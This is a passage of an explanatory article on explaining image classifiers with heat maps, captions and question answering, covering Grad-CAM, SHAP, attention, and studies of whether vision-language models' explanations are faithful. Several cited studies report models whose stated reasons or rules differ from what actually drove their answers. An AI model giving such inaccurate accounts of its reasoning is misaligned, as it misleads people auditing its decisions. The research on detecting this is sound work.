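# Explaining image classifiers by captioning and questioning the regions they attend to

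## Heat maps, captions and questions about images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "Siberian husky" or "hip fracture". Most classifiers today are neural networks with millions of numerical settings adjusted during training, and nobody can work out the reason for a particular label by reading those numbers. Researchers have therefore built tools that try to explain single decisions. The best known is the heat map, or saliency map, an overlay that rates how important each part of the picture is to the classifier's score. Because a heat map has no words, some researchers have added a model that captions the highlighted part of the picture or answers questions about it, and they offer the text as the reason for the label.

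### From pixels to a label

Much of the work on heat maps was done on convolutional networks, a family of classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained such a network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes and then examined what its layers responded to.

A picture enters such a network as a grid of colour values. The first layer slides small filters over the grid (96 of them in this network). Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature channel, with high numbers wherever the picture fits the filter's pattern. The second layer runs its own filters over the first layer's channels, and so on. Training produces the filters. Zeiler and Fergus found second-layer channels that responded to corners and edges, third-layer channels for textures such as mesh, fourth-layer channels for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels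 for whole objects such as keyboards.

The last layers combine the channels into one raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. With logits of 4 for "husky", 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "flute", the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the program outputs "husky". The user sees the label and probabilities, but not which pixels or channels produced them.

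### Making a heat map

One way to find the parts of a picture that matter to a logit is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the logit would change if a given pixel changed slightly. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make early heat maps, each specific to one picture and one label. Pixel-level maps show fine detail but can differ little between labels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied a later refinement, guided backpropagation, to a photograph of a cat and a dog and got nearly the same map for both labels.

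Their alternative, Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), is now in wide use. It takes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Channels there respond to things like faces and legs, and they still keep a rough record of position, which the layers after them lose. For a chosen label, the method computes the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of every channel. It averages those gradients over each channel, so that each channel gets a single weight. It then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together cell by cell, and sets every negative total to zero. In symbols:

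$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit for label $c$, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells in a channel, $\alpha_k^c$ is the weight of channel $k$ for label $c$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose the last layer has only two channels, each a 2×2 grid of cells, and the label is "dog". The gradients of the dog logit with respect to the four cells of channel 1 are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which average 0.5. For channel 2 they are −0.4, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, which average −0.25, so more of whatever channel 2 responds to would lower the dog logit.

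| Cell | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | 0.5 × channel 1 − 0.25 × channel 2 | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1.0 | 0 |

The map for "dog" is hottest at the top left. If "cat" had the same two weights in reverse, its map would be hottest at the bottom right. Places with negative totals count against the label and often belong to another object. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the final step, their maps sometimes spread beyond the labeled object.

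A real network has hundreds of channels at this layer and, in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mostly used, a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches the grid to the size of the picture and colours it, which produces the soft blobs in published examples. A threshold is then needed to turn a blob into a highlighted region, a part of the picture that one can crop, mask or outline. In one of their tests, they kept everything above 15% of the map's maximum and drew a box around the largest connected patch.

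Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct label. With a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible. Each position of the square requires another run, whereas Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. The two methods agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.254 over 2,510 images in tests by Selvaraju and colleagues (1 would mean the same ordering of importance, 0 no relation). The older methods they compared had lower correlations with occlusion.

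Shapley-value maps use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built their method SHAP on this rule in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The players are the features of the input, the winnings are the model's output, and a feature's share is the average change in output when it joins, over all the sets of features that might already be present. In an image, the features are pixels or patches, and software masks the absent ones. Twenty patches already make about a million sets, so computing exact values for single pixels is infeasible. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, approximate them by merging similar neighbouring pixels into a tree of regions and splitting only the regions that prove important, with a limit of 100 to 1,000 runs of the classifier. *Explainable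 Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for analysing tissue slides, still classes SHAP on whole images as experimental and warns that its values on raw pixels can look noisy.

### Attention maps

Software computes all of these heat maps after the classifier has run, so they don't affect the label. An attention map, by contrast, is part of a model's computation. It consists of the weights the model uses to combine information from different places in the picture.

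In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built attention into a network that writes captions. The network represents each location in the picture with a list of numbers called a feature vector. Before choosing each word, it gives every location a positive weight, and the weights add up to one. In the simpler of the paper's two versions, the weighted average of the vectors feeds into the choice of the word. The weights depend on the words so far, so they shift as the caption grows, and different weights could have led to a different caption.

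Heat maps can be made even for models that have no attention mechanism. In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016) took such a model, which answers questions about pictures, covered the picture one cell at a time on a 16-by-16 grid, and recorded how much the probability of the model's answer fell. A captioning network's attention map relates to the words of the caption. If a different network supplied the label, the map is no evidence about that network's decision.

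### Captions and questions

Image captioning is the task of writing a sentence about a picture. Xu and colleagues' design, typical of the mid-2010s, uses a convolutional network to turn the picture into vectors and a second network to turn the vectors into text, one word at a time. *DenseCap* (Johnson, Karpathy and Li, 2015) introduced dense captioning, in which the model picks out many regions and writes a caption for each. This task generalizes both object detection, where each caption is one word, and ordinary captioning, where a single region covers the whole picture.

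For a picture of typical size, their model proposes 17,280 boxes, keeps the 300 in which it has most confidence, condenses each into a code of 4,096 numbers and passes the codes to a language model. It was trained on 4.1 million descriptions, such as "mane of a zebra" and "red light", written by online workers who drew a box on a picture and described its contents. Choosing the regions was a large part of the difficulty. A combined score for placing and wording the captions rose from 5.4 with the model's own boxes to 27.0 with the workers' boxes. The workers, however, boxed what they found worth describing, and a classifier may have relied on something else in the picture. A caption meant to explain the classifier's label therefore needs a region that comes from the classifier.

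Visual question answering (VQA) lets the user choose the topic. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the task as answering a free-form, natural-language question about an image, and collected about 760,000 questions with ten answers each. The questions range from "How many bikes are there?" to "Is this a vegetarian pizza?". The paper also tested how well people could answer using a caption instead of the picture. People got 41% right with only the question, 57% when they also had a human-written caption, and 83% when they saw the picture. A general caption leaves out much of the detail needed to answer specific questions.

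The early VQA models were themselves classifiers. Agrawal and colleagues' best model chose among the 1,000 most common answers and scored 58%. The same language component scored 50% without any image, so much of that score did not depend on the picture. Many questions have a likely answer whatever the photograph shows, such as "yellow" for the colour of a banana. According to *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of the field, researchers made a second version of the dataset, with twice as many question-answer pairs, to address this language bias.

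VQA models used attention almost from the start. In *Where To Look*, Shih, Singh and Hoiem (2015) took 100 candidate regions from each picture, scored each for its relevance to the question and a candidate answer, and weighted the regions by those scores. For "What color is the walk light?" most of the weight should fall on the lamp. Weighting the regions raised overall accuracy on multiple-choice questions slightly, from 57.8% with the whole picture to 58.9%, but Shih and colleagues report a significant improvement on questions about colour.

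Vision-language models (VLMs) have since become the usual tool for both captioning and VQA. In the common design, one network turns image patches into vectors, and a large language model uses those vectors and the user's text to generate a reply that isn't limited to a fixed list of answers. The same model can caption a whole image, describe a crop or an outlined area, and answer follow-up questions.

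### Where without what

The case for adding words to heat maps starts from an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin shows a photograph of a Siberian husky with two maps, one of the evidence that the animal is a husky and one of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The maps look essentially the same. (Rudin calls them attention maps in the figure and saliency maps in the text; writers do not always distinguish the terms.) Someone who saw only the first map would probably conclude that the classifier had recognised the dog. Rudin objects that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

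Grad-CAM does better than this on the photograph of the cat and the dog, but there the two labels belong to different objects in different places. When a picture has one main object, maps for different labels may all highlight it. Each channel responds to its own kind of pattern, but Grad-CAM adds the channels together and keeps only the total for each cell, so the map doesn't show which patterns contributed. If one channel responded to fur and another to long thin shapes, and both peaked in the same cell, the classifier could use the first for "husky" and the second for "flute", and the two maps would be identical.

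In practice, people have to work out for themselves what a classifier is using in the region a heat map highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, but its test accuracy was only 82%. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. The researchers suspected that the classifier was using gender as a cue, and the training pictures supported this: 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, a retrained classifier reached 90% on a more balanced test set. The maps were useful, but heat on a face could also have meant glasses or a surgical mask, so the researchers had to guess the cue and check their guess by counting the training pictures.

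Oakden-Rayner makes a similar point about radiology in *Explain yourself, machine. Producing simple text descriptions for AI interpretability*. A radiologist's report states both where an abnormality is and what it looks like, and a doctor can check one against the other. A heat map shows at best the location, and it is unclear what a highlighted area would mean on an X-ray with no fracture. Oakden-Rayner's team added a sentence generator with a 26-word vocabulary to a hip-fracture detector and asked five doctors how much they trusted the explanations. The doctors much preferred sentences to heat maps, and liked the two together best. Their ratings measure how convincing the sentences were, not whether they matched the detector's reasons.

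One way to explain a heat map in words is to have a single system both classify and explain. The hip-fracture detector works this way, generating sentences from its own internal features. The other way is to keep the classifier separate from the model that writes the caption or answer. The user takes a region highlighted by a heat map of the classifier's decision, passes it to a vision-language model (VLM) and asks what is in it. The VLM has no access to the classifier's channels or logits. It receives only the classifier's choice of region and sometimes its label, which the user includes in the question.

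## Models that classify and explain in the same system

In *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016), Hendricks, Akata and colleagues built what they believed was the first deep network to give reasons for its image labels in sentences. The network labels a photograph of a bird and then completes a phrase such as "This is a western grebe because". Several later systems build on its design, and the main dispute about all of them concerns a distinction that Hendricks and colleagues drew in the 2016 paper.

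### Justification and introspection

Introspection, in their sense, explains how the network reached its output. Their example is that a bird is a western grebe because "filter 2 has a high activation". A justification names visible evidence that fits the output, such as the bird's red eyes. This justification can be true of the bird, and useful to someone learning to recognise grebes, even if the network ignored the eyes.

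Hendricks and colleagues chose justification because they expected it to help people who know little about computer vision. The choice suits a bird guide. It suits an auditor less well, since someone deciding whether to trust the classifier on the next photograph needs to know what it relied on in this one. (Researchers now call an explanation faithful if it names what drove the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing.)

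In their view, a good justification has to fit both the photograph and the species. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" describes a photograph of a grebe, but it also fits a Laysan albatross. A definition of the species, however, may list markings that this particular bird lacks or that the photograph hides.

### Writing reasons for bird labels

The system starts with a bird classifier that is right about 84% of the time. The classifier condenses each photograph into 8,192 numbers and predicts a species. A sentence generator takes those numbers and a code for the predicted species, and writes one word at a time. To make the codes, the researchers trained a captioning network on the bird pictures and averaged its internal states over the sentences for each species. Each code therefore reflects much of the vocabulary usually used to describe that species.

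Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t},I,C)\;-\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde w}\big[\,p(C\mid \tilde w)\,\big]$$

Here $I$ is the photograph, $C$ the species, $w$ the words of a human-written sentence about the photograph, $N$ the number of examples in a training batch, $\tilde w$ a sentence sampled from the generator, and $\lambda$ a weight that balances the two terms. The first term, the relevance loss, falls as the generator assigns higher probability to the words in the human-written sentence. The second term is a reward. A separate text classifier predicts the species from the generated sentence alone, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the correct species.

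Suppose the text classifier gives "bronzed cowbird" a probability of 0.02 after reading "a black bird with a pointy bill" and 0.40 after reading "a black bird with a red eye". The second sentence gets twenty times the reward. Gradients cannot pass through the step in which the generator picks a word, so training uses a reinforcement learning method that samples a whole sentence and raises its probability in proportion to the reward.

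The relevance loss rewards agreement with what people wrote, and the reward favours text from which someone could guess the label. Training never compares the text with the features that raised the classifier's logit, so neither term measures whether the text gives the classifier's reasons.

The experiment used 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species, with five descriptive sentences for each photograph. Nobody had asked the people who wrote the sentences why a bird belonged to its species. Hendricks and colleagues trained five generators to separate the effects of the photograph, the label and the reward.

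| Generator | Photograph | Label | Reward | CIDEr (higher is better) | Class rank (1 to 200, lower is better) | Bird watchers' mean rank (1 to 5, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | yes | no | no | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | no | yes | no | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Photograph and label | yes | yes | no | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Photograph and reward | yes | no | yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
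| Full model | yes | yes | yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

CIDEr measures how many phrases a generated sentence shares with human-written sentences about the same photograph, giving more weight to phrases that are rare in the collection. Class rank orders the 200 species by how closely the generated sentence matches human-written sentences about each one, and records the position of the correct species. The full model scores best on both measures, by a clear margin on CIDEr.

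The last column gives the mean ranks from two experienced bird watchers, who ranked the five sentences for each of 91 random photographs by how well they explained the classification. The full model's mean rank was 2.78, against 3.11 for plain descriptions. Random ranking would have given every generator a mean of about 3, so the preference is mild. The definition generator, which received no photograph, came second at 2.92. (The paper's prose puts descriptions second, but its table does not.) The full model's lead of 0.14 is small for a test with two raters and 91 photographs. The bird watchers ranked stock text about the species almost as highly as text written from the picture, so their rankings are weak evidence of how the classifier used the picture.

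The full model uses the photograph. For downy woodpeckers, the definition generator always mentioned a red spot on the head. The full model mentioned the spot for a bird that had one and left it out for a bird that did not.

Hendricks and colleagues also deliberately gave the generator wrong labels. They had it describe photographs of a Baltimore oriole, a cliff swallow and a painted bunting, each under all three names. With the label "painted bunting", it described the cliff swallow as "a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", colours the bird does not have. Under the same label, it described the oriole as having a red belly, a green head and a yellow throat, in exactly the same sentence it wrote for the real painted bunting. Hendricks and colleagues note that red and yellow are at least close to an oriole's orange, so the picture may have had some influence. Even so, each photograph's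 visual features stayed the same, and the generator wrote a sentence to fit whichever label it received. It also receives a wrong label whenever the classifier makes a mistake.

### Checking that the named parts are there

A generator rewarded for mentioning distinctive features can learn to mention a marking that is typical of a species even when the photograph doesn't show it. For example, the 2016 model described a pigeon guillemot's black beak as orange. *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (Hendricks, Hu and colleagues, 2017) added a check called a phrase-critic.

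The generator first samples 100 candidate sentences. A rule-based program cuts each sentence into phrases such as "red beak" and "black face", and a localisation model finds the box in the photograph that best fits each phrase and scores the fit. The raw scores are hard to compare across phrases. A correct "yellow belly" can score well below a correct "yellow eye" because a belly has a vaguer outline. The critic is a small network that combines all the phrases, boxes and scores for a sentence into one number.

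To train it, the researchers paired true sentences with copies in which they had flipped a colour or a size, so that "red head" became "black head". The loss for a pair is

$$\max\big(0,\; S_{\text{false}} - S_{\text{true}} + 1\big)$$

where $S$ is the critic's score. If the true sentence scores 1.4 and the false one 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and it reaches zero only when the true sentence leads by a full point. The flipped copies make the task harder than random mismatches would, since a sentence about a cardinal is too obviously wrong for a photograph of a crow. The final choice among the 100 candidates also takes fluency into account. Otherwise a sentence that mentioned the same long neck twice could win.

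For a photograph of a Brewer's blackbird, the sentence the critic ranked highest mentioned the white eye, which is the best feature for telling that bird from other black birds. The sentence it ranked lowest described a "shiny all blue bird". On 100 random test photographs, 85% of the attributes in the sentences the critic chose matched the picture, compared with 79% when the researchers chose sentences by fluency alone.

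This makes the explanations modestly more accurate about the bird but no more accurate about the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues say that their system provides justifications, not introspection. The boxes come from the localisation model, which learned from a different set of pictures to match phrases with regions and has no access to the classifier's decision. A user could still mistake a box around the white eye for a record of what the classifier attended to.

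### Text with a pointing map

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, wanted a system that both writes a reason and points to the evidence. They first collected two datasets of explanations that people wrote specifically to justify an answer or label. VQA-X has 41,817 explanations for answers to questions about photographs, and ACT-X has 54,090 explanations for labels such as "mowing lawn" on 18,030 photographs of 397 activities. For ACT-X, workers saw the correct label and completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing [activity] because". Other workers outlined the parts of some pictures that best justified the answer. All of these people were explaining correct answers rather than a network's behaviour.

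The system first answers a question about a picture by dividing the picture into a 14-by-14 grid, giving each cell an attention weight and using the weighted features to choose an answer. It then computes a second set of attention weights from the same image features, the question and the chosen answer. The user sees this second map, not the first. A text generator uses the features the second map picks out to write a reason, such as "it contains a variety of vegetables on the table" for the answer "yes" to "Is this a healthy meal?". The system learned the second map without being trained on where to point, because better-placed weights made it easier to reproduce people's sentences.

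Judges compared generated reasons with human ones, without knowing which was which, for 1,000 correctly answered examples from each dataset. They rated the generated reason as good as or better than the human one in 45.1% of cases on VQA-X and 38.2% on ACT-X. Without the pointing map, those figures fell to 40.1% and 21.4%. The 2016 bird method, retrained on descriptions of the activity pictures, scored 17.4% on ACT-X.

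The results for pointing bear more directly on introspection. Park and colleagues used rank correlation to compare both attention maps with the regions that workers had outlined. On VQA-X, the answering part's map scored 0.22 and the explaining part's map scored 0.34. On ACT-X, the scores were 0.01 and 0.39. They present this as a success because learning to write explanations improved the pointing. For an auditor it is a warning, because on the activity pictures in ACT-X, the weights that fed the label had almost no relation to the regions people would pick, and the system displayed a different map that matched those regions much better. Even the weights that fed the label would have been an incomplete record of what drove the answer.

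In one test, the explanations helped people guess whether the system had answered correctly. Participants saw a picture, a question, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's answer. The system was right half the time. Without an explanation, participants guessed correctly 57.5% of the time on VQA-X and 51.5% on ACT-X. With both the text and the pointing map, they reached 70.0% and 80.5%.

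Much of that gain probably comes from the explanation revealing the system's answer. When the system mistook a man painting the inside of a house for someone vacuuming, it wrote that he was "pushing a vacuum cleaner". Anyone who knew that the correct label was "painting" could tell that the system was wrong, whether or not the explanation was faithful. Park and colleagues call this kind of explanation a "third-person, post-hoc rationalization", like one person's account of why another person acted.

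### Translating attention into sentences

A more direct approach is to translate the attention that produced the answer into words. Salewski, Koepke and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Zero-shot Translation of Attention Patterns in VQA Models to Natural Language* with ZS-A2T, a method that needs no training on explanations.

First, a VQA model answers a question about a picture. The method then uses attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the model's layers, to estimate how much each part of the picture contributed to the answer. It blanks out everything below a threshold to produce a masked picture that shows only the regions with high attention. A separate large language model, which has no access to the picture, receives the question, the answer and an instruction to explain, and writes its explanation after the word "because".

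The masked picture steers the choice of each word. The language model proposes 45 candidates for the next word and completes a trial sentence for each. The VQA model's own encoders, which can score how well a text matches an image, compare every trial sentence with the masked picture. The winning word is the one with the highest value of

$$p_{\text{language}} + 0.7 \times \text{match}$$

Suppose the language model gives "full" a probability of 0.35 and "yellow" 0.30, and the match scores are 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are 0.49 and 0.65, so the sentence continues with "yellow".

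Salewski and colleagues scored the sentences against the human explanations in VQA-X. ZS-A2T reached a CIDEr score of 38.1, about twice the 19.9 of the best image-captioning method they adapted to the task. Masking the picture with the attention map contributed very little to that score. When the encoders received the whole picture instead, ZS-A2T still scored 37.6 and did slightly better on one of the other four measures. The prompt and the language model mattered far more. Leaving out the instruction to answer and explain cut the score to 21.6, and using a language model with 1.3 billion parameters instead of 6.7 billion cut it to 28.9.

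Salewski and colleagues suggest that the language model can often work out a common-sense reason from the question and answer alone. In one of their examples, the explanation is that the person is tired, which is plausible but refers to nothing in the picture. They also suggest that the VQA model may have reasoned wrongly and that rollout may have failed to find the regions responsible. Either way, if a model had answered correctly because of some odd detail in the background, an accurate sentence about that detail would have scored badly, because the test compared sentences with what people wrote. Salewski and colleagues do not claim that their sentences are explanations, and they say that faithfulness to the VQA model is hard to quantify.

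### Vision-language models that explain their own labels

A VLM classifies and explains with the same network. It writes the label as text, and if the user asks why, it generates a reason from the image, its label and the question. The internal vectors it computed while producing the label are still available when it writes the reason, so in principle it is better placed to introspect than any of the earlier systems.

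In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) compared where VLMs attend with what they write, using questions about text in photographs, such as the wording on a sign. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, here another name for a VLM.) They divided the attention inside the box containing the answer by the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the picture. In most layers of the four models they studied, the ratio was clearly above 1, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

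Their explanation is that the models found the right place but could not make out the detail. When the text filled less than 0.5% of the picture, one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, answered 39% of the questions correctly. Supplying an enlarged crop of the right region alongside the picture raised this to 70%. The same addition raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 66% to 76%.

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four families of VLMs and attributed it more to language. In their deeper layers, the models attended much more to the patches that people had marked as evidence than to other patches, even when the answer was wrong. In one case, a model connected the brand name Logitech with a "nano receiver" that the picture did not support, probably because the two terms often occur together in text. When Liu and colleagues highlighted the regions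 that the model's deep layers had picked out and ran the model again on the altered picture, accuracy rose. This suggests that the model had located useful information the first time but failed to use it.

These two diagnoses are compatible, and later work has found both kinds of failure. *InCue* (2026) describes a method that strengthens attention to the target of a question. The method fails when the target is so small that the model's image vectors have already lost the detail. It also fails when the model answers with what is typical instead of what the image shows, such as calling a fire hydrant red or a tablecloth white. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports similar cases with altered flags, car logos and three-legged animals, in which the model attended to the unusual detail but still gave the wrong count.

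The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) includes an example where the model correctly answered a counting question about several images while its attention converged on the wrong image.

Attention does affect accuracy. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, hid the 30% of patches with the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in one model and 11.3 in another. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) also reports a clear drop in accuracy after researchers weakened attention to the regions relevant to the answer. But Mann and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.001 over 3,090 examples) between how tightly attention was focused and whether the answer was correct.

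They found a much better signal of whether an answer was correct in the models' later internal vectors. On yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, a simple classifier trained on a single layer separated correct from incorrect answers almost perfectly in two of the three models. A picture of the model's attention does not show this information.

### Heat maps for whole replies

Raw attention is a crude measure, and a VLM's reply may contain several sentences, each about a different part of the picture. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) produces a heat map for such replies. For each word in the reply, it multiplies the model's attention weights by the positive gradients of that word's logit, gives more weight to deeper layers and layers with strong gradients, and traces the result back to the image patches to produce a map. It then averages these maps, giving more weight to words that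 the model generated with confidence and that relate closely to the question.

Shen tested the maps by deleting the highest-ranked patches and measuring how much of the model's confidence in its original reply remained. Averaged over the deletion of the top 30% of patches, the fraction remaining was 0.617 with GLIMPSE's ranking, 0.723 with raw attention and 0.782 with Grad-CAM, so GLIMPSE identified patches that mattered more to the reply. Maps of where people look when they answer the same questions did slightly better, at 0.589, even though GLIMPSE uses the model's own attention and gradients and these maps do not.

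GLIMPSE's maps agreed only weakly with the human maps (rank correlation 0.250), though far better than raw attention did (0.015). An earlier study, using a different method, reported −0.20 and concluded that VLMs attend to quite different places from people. Shen used another model and possibly other pictures, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap between them is a reason for caution. Whether a VLM's words match its attention depends partly on which heat map the researcher chooses.

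Shen's individual cases show words and maps agreeing in some replies and parting in others:

- Asked what type of tennis court a picture showed, the model answered that it was clay and cited the orange surface and the lines. The map highlighted the surface and the lines, although people had looked at the player.
- Asked about the light source in a room, the model named a ceiling fan with a built-in light. The map highlighted the fan and almost ignored a sunlit window, which was the correct answer. The reply was wrong, but it matched the map.
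- Asked which sex used a restroom, the model answered that both did and cited "urinals and sinks". The map was concentrated on the sinks. The urinal, which should have led to the answer "male", had little weight in the map despite its place in the sentence.
- Asked what was in some dishes, the model listed noodles among other foods. The map for that word pointed to an area with nothing resembling noodles.

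The restroom example is the most troubling of these for an auditor. Every object mentioned in the sentence was in the picture, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that the urinals influenced the model's decision.

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to close such gaps through training. Their models write out their reasoning before they answer. The method estimates how much each image patch contributes to the reasoning words and how much those words contribute to the answer, then combines the two into a heat map. During reinforcement learning, the model earns one reward for a correct answer, one for the right format, and one equal to the share of the heat that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant part of the image.

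On held-out questions, the hottest point of the map fell inside the box 38.6% of the time after training, up from 24.5% for the original model. The same reinforcement learning without the heat-map reward reached 32.6%, so that reward accounts for less than half of the gain. Accuracy improved on most benchmarks, for example from 84.0% to 88.2% on questions about charts, and fell by a point on one general test. The higher accuracy suggests that the model actually used the relevant regions more.

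The result is weaker as evidence about explanations. The boxes mark where people think the evidence is, so training pushes the heat maps towards what people expect to see. No part of the reward compares the words of the reasoning with the region. The reward is also a proportion, so a faint map in the right place earns as much as a strong one. A model that skips its own reasoning and answers straight from the picture may therefore not get the low reward that Gong and colleagues expect. They acknowledge that their map counts only direct contributions, which keeps it fast enough to use in training, and that other methods may be more faithful.

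### Whether shared features make the words a report

The best argument for classifying and explaining in the same system is that the explanation generator can work from the features that produced the label, including any errors in them. A separate captioning model has only the information about the classifier that the user gives it. If the classifier's features encode a red eyebrow as a red eye, the explanation can repeat that mistake, and an alert reader may catch it.

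In *CAuSE* (2025), the generator starts each explanation from the hidden state of the classifier it explains. The paper argues that the classifier's decision process therefore directly informs the words. VLMs prompted or fine-tuned to explain the same classifiers did significantly worse than CAuSE on all of the paper's measures.

However, a sentence generator with access to the classifier's features may not mention the ones that determined the label. Suppose a bird classifier's features include one for a red eye, with a value of 0.9, and one for open water, with a value of 0.8. For the label "western grebe", the classifier multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 2.0. The eye adds 0.09 to the logit and the water adds 1.6, so the label rests almost entirely on the water. The sentence generator receives the same two features, but it was trained on human descriptions of birds, which mention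 eyes much more often than the water behind them. It writes "because it has a red eye". A phrase-critic would approve the sentence because the eye is in the image, but the sentence gives the wrong reason for the classifier's decision.

The generator in this example learned its own weights for a different task, as did the bird system's generator and the explaining part of Park and colleagues' system. The published results for these two systems fit the example well. Changing only the label could fill a sentence with the wrong colours, and the map shown to the user differed from the map used to produce the answer. Both generators receive the label as an input, which is enough to keep their explanations consistent with the system's mistakes, as with the vacuum cleaner, even though defenders can cite that consistency in their favour.

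The example applies less directly to a VLM, because a VLM has no separate generator with its own weights. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) used partly coloured line drawings to test whether VLMs use their access to their own computation when they describe themselves. They asked five VLMs how much of an object had to be red before it counted as red, and then asked what colour the object was. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases for objects with a familiar colour. In one reply it set the threshold at 50%, described the apple as "predominantly white", and answered "red".

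The models could estimate the coloured share accurately, so perceptual error does not explain the result. Their answers were close to people's for plain shapes, which have no usual colour. Four of the five models named the usual colour for 15% to 25% of the familiar objects that had no colour in them. What the models had learned about objects such as apples appears to have influenced the label without entering the stated rule. The stated rules were also unstable, with higher thresholds when more of the drawing was coloured.

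The results for people are less clear-cut than the paper's title, which says that humans follow their rules. The 173 participants who took the same test gave an average threshold of about 60% when asked at the start, but began to call objects coloured at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this gap to a known tendency to overestimate how much of an area is coloured. They note in support that both figures fell, to 52% and 26%, when the question came at the end. Their explanation is reasonable, but it suggests that people's self-reports are more consistent than accurate.

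Experiments that alter the picture give a more direct answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) used 5,307 test cases built from about 3,400 pictures. Each test removed one object from a picture and measured how far the answers of eight VLMs shifted. The models' explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had greatly changed the answer probabilities, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal had hardly changed them. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edited the things that a VLM had cited as its reasons and also found substantial gaps in faithfulness.

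The eight-model study has one result that favours self-explanation. Explanations that models wrote after their answers were more likely to mention the objects that mattered than reasoning they wrote beforehand. This is surprising because reasoning written first can influence the answer, so one might expect it to be more faithful. Someone questioning a VLM about its own label may therefore do better to ask for the label before the reason, then remove the object named in the reason from the picture and ask for the label again.

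## A second model describes and questions the highlighted region

A classifier that outputs only labels needs a second model, the answering model, to supply the words. Since 2023, researchers have published several systems that pair the two. Their parts differ, but most of them follow roughly the same procedure:

1. The classifier gives the picture a label.
2. An explanation method computes a heat map for that label.
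3. Software turns the heat map into a region.
4. The answering model receives the region as a crop, an outline, an overlay or a mask.
5. A user, or a fixed prompt, asks the answering model about it.
6. The user reads the answer as an explanation of the label.

The classifier takes part only in the first two steps. The text the user reads also depends on choices by the system's designers, and each choice removes information from the heat map or adds information that was not in it.

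### From a heat map to a region

Designers first have to choose which label to explain. Most systems explain only the top one, so the user cannot spot a case like Rudin's husky, where the map for "transverse flute" looked the same as the map for "husky". Explaining the runner-up too requires another heat map and caption. The choice of heat-map method also matters, because methods that highlight different regions lead to different descriptions.

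The usual way to get a region is to apply a threshold to the heatmap. In a photograph of a husky, the heat might be 0.9 on one ear, 0.45 on the snow beside the head and 0.3 on the body. A threshold of 0.4 keeps the ear and the snow, while 0.5 keeps only the ear. If the answering model receives only the region, its input doesn't show that the ear had twice the heat of the snow. A rectangular box around the region also includes corner pixels that had little or no heat.

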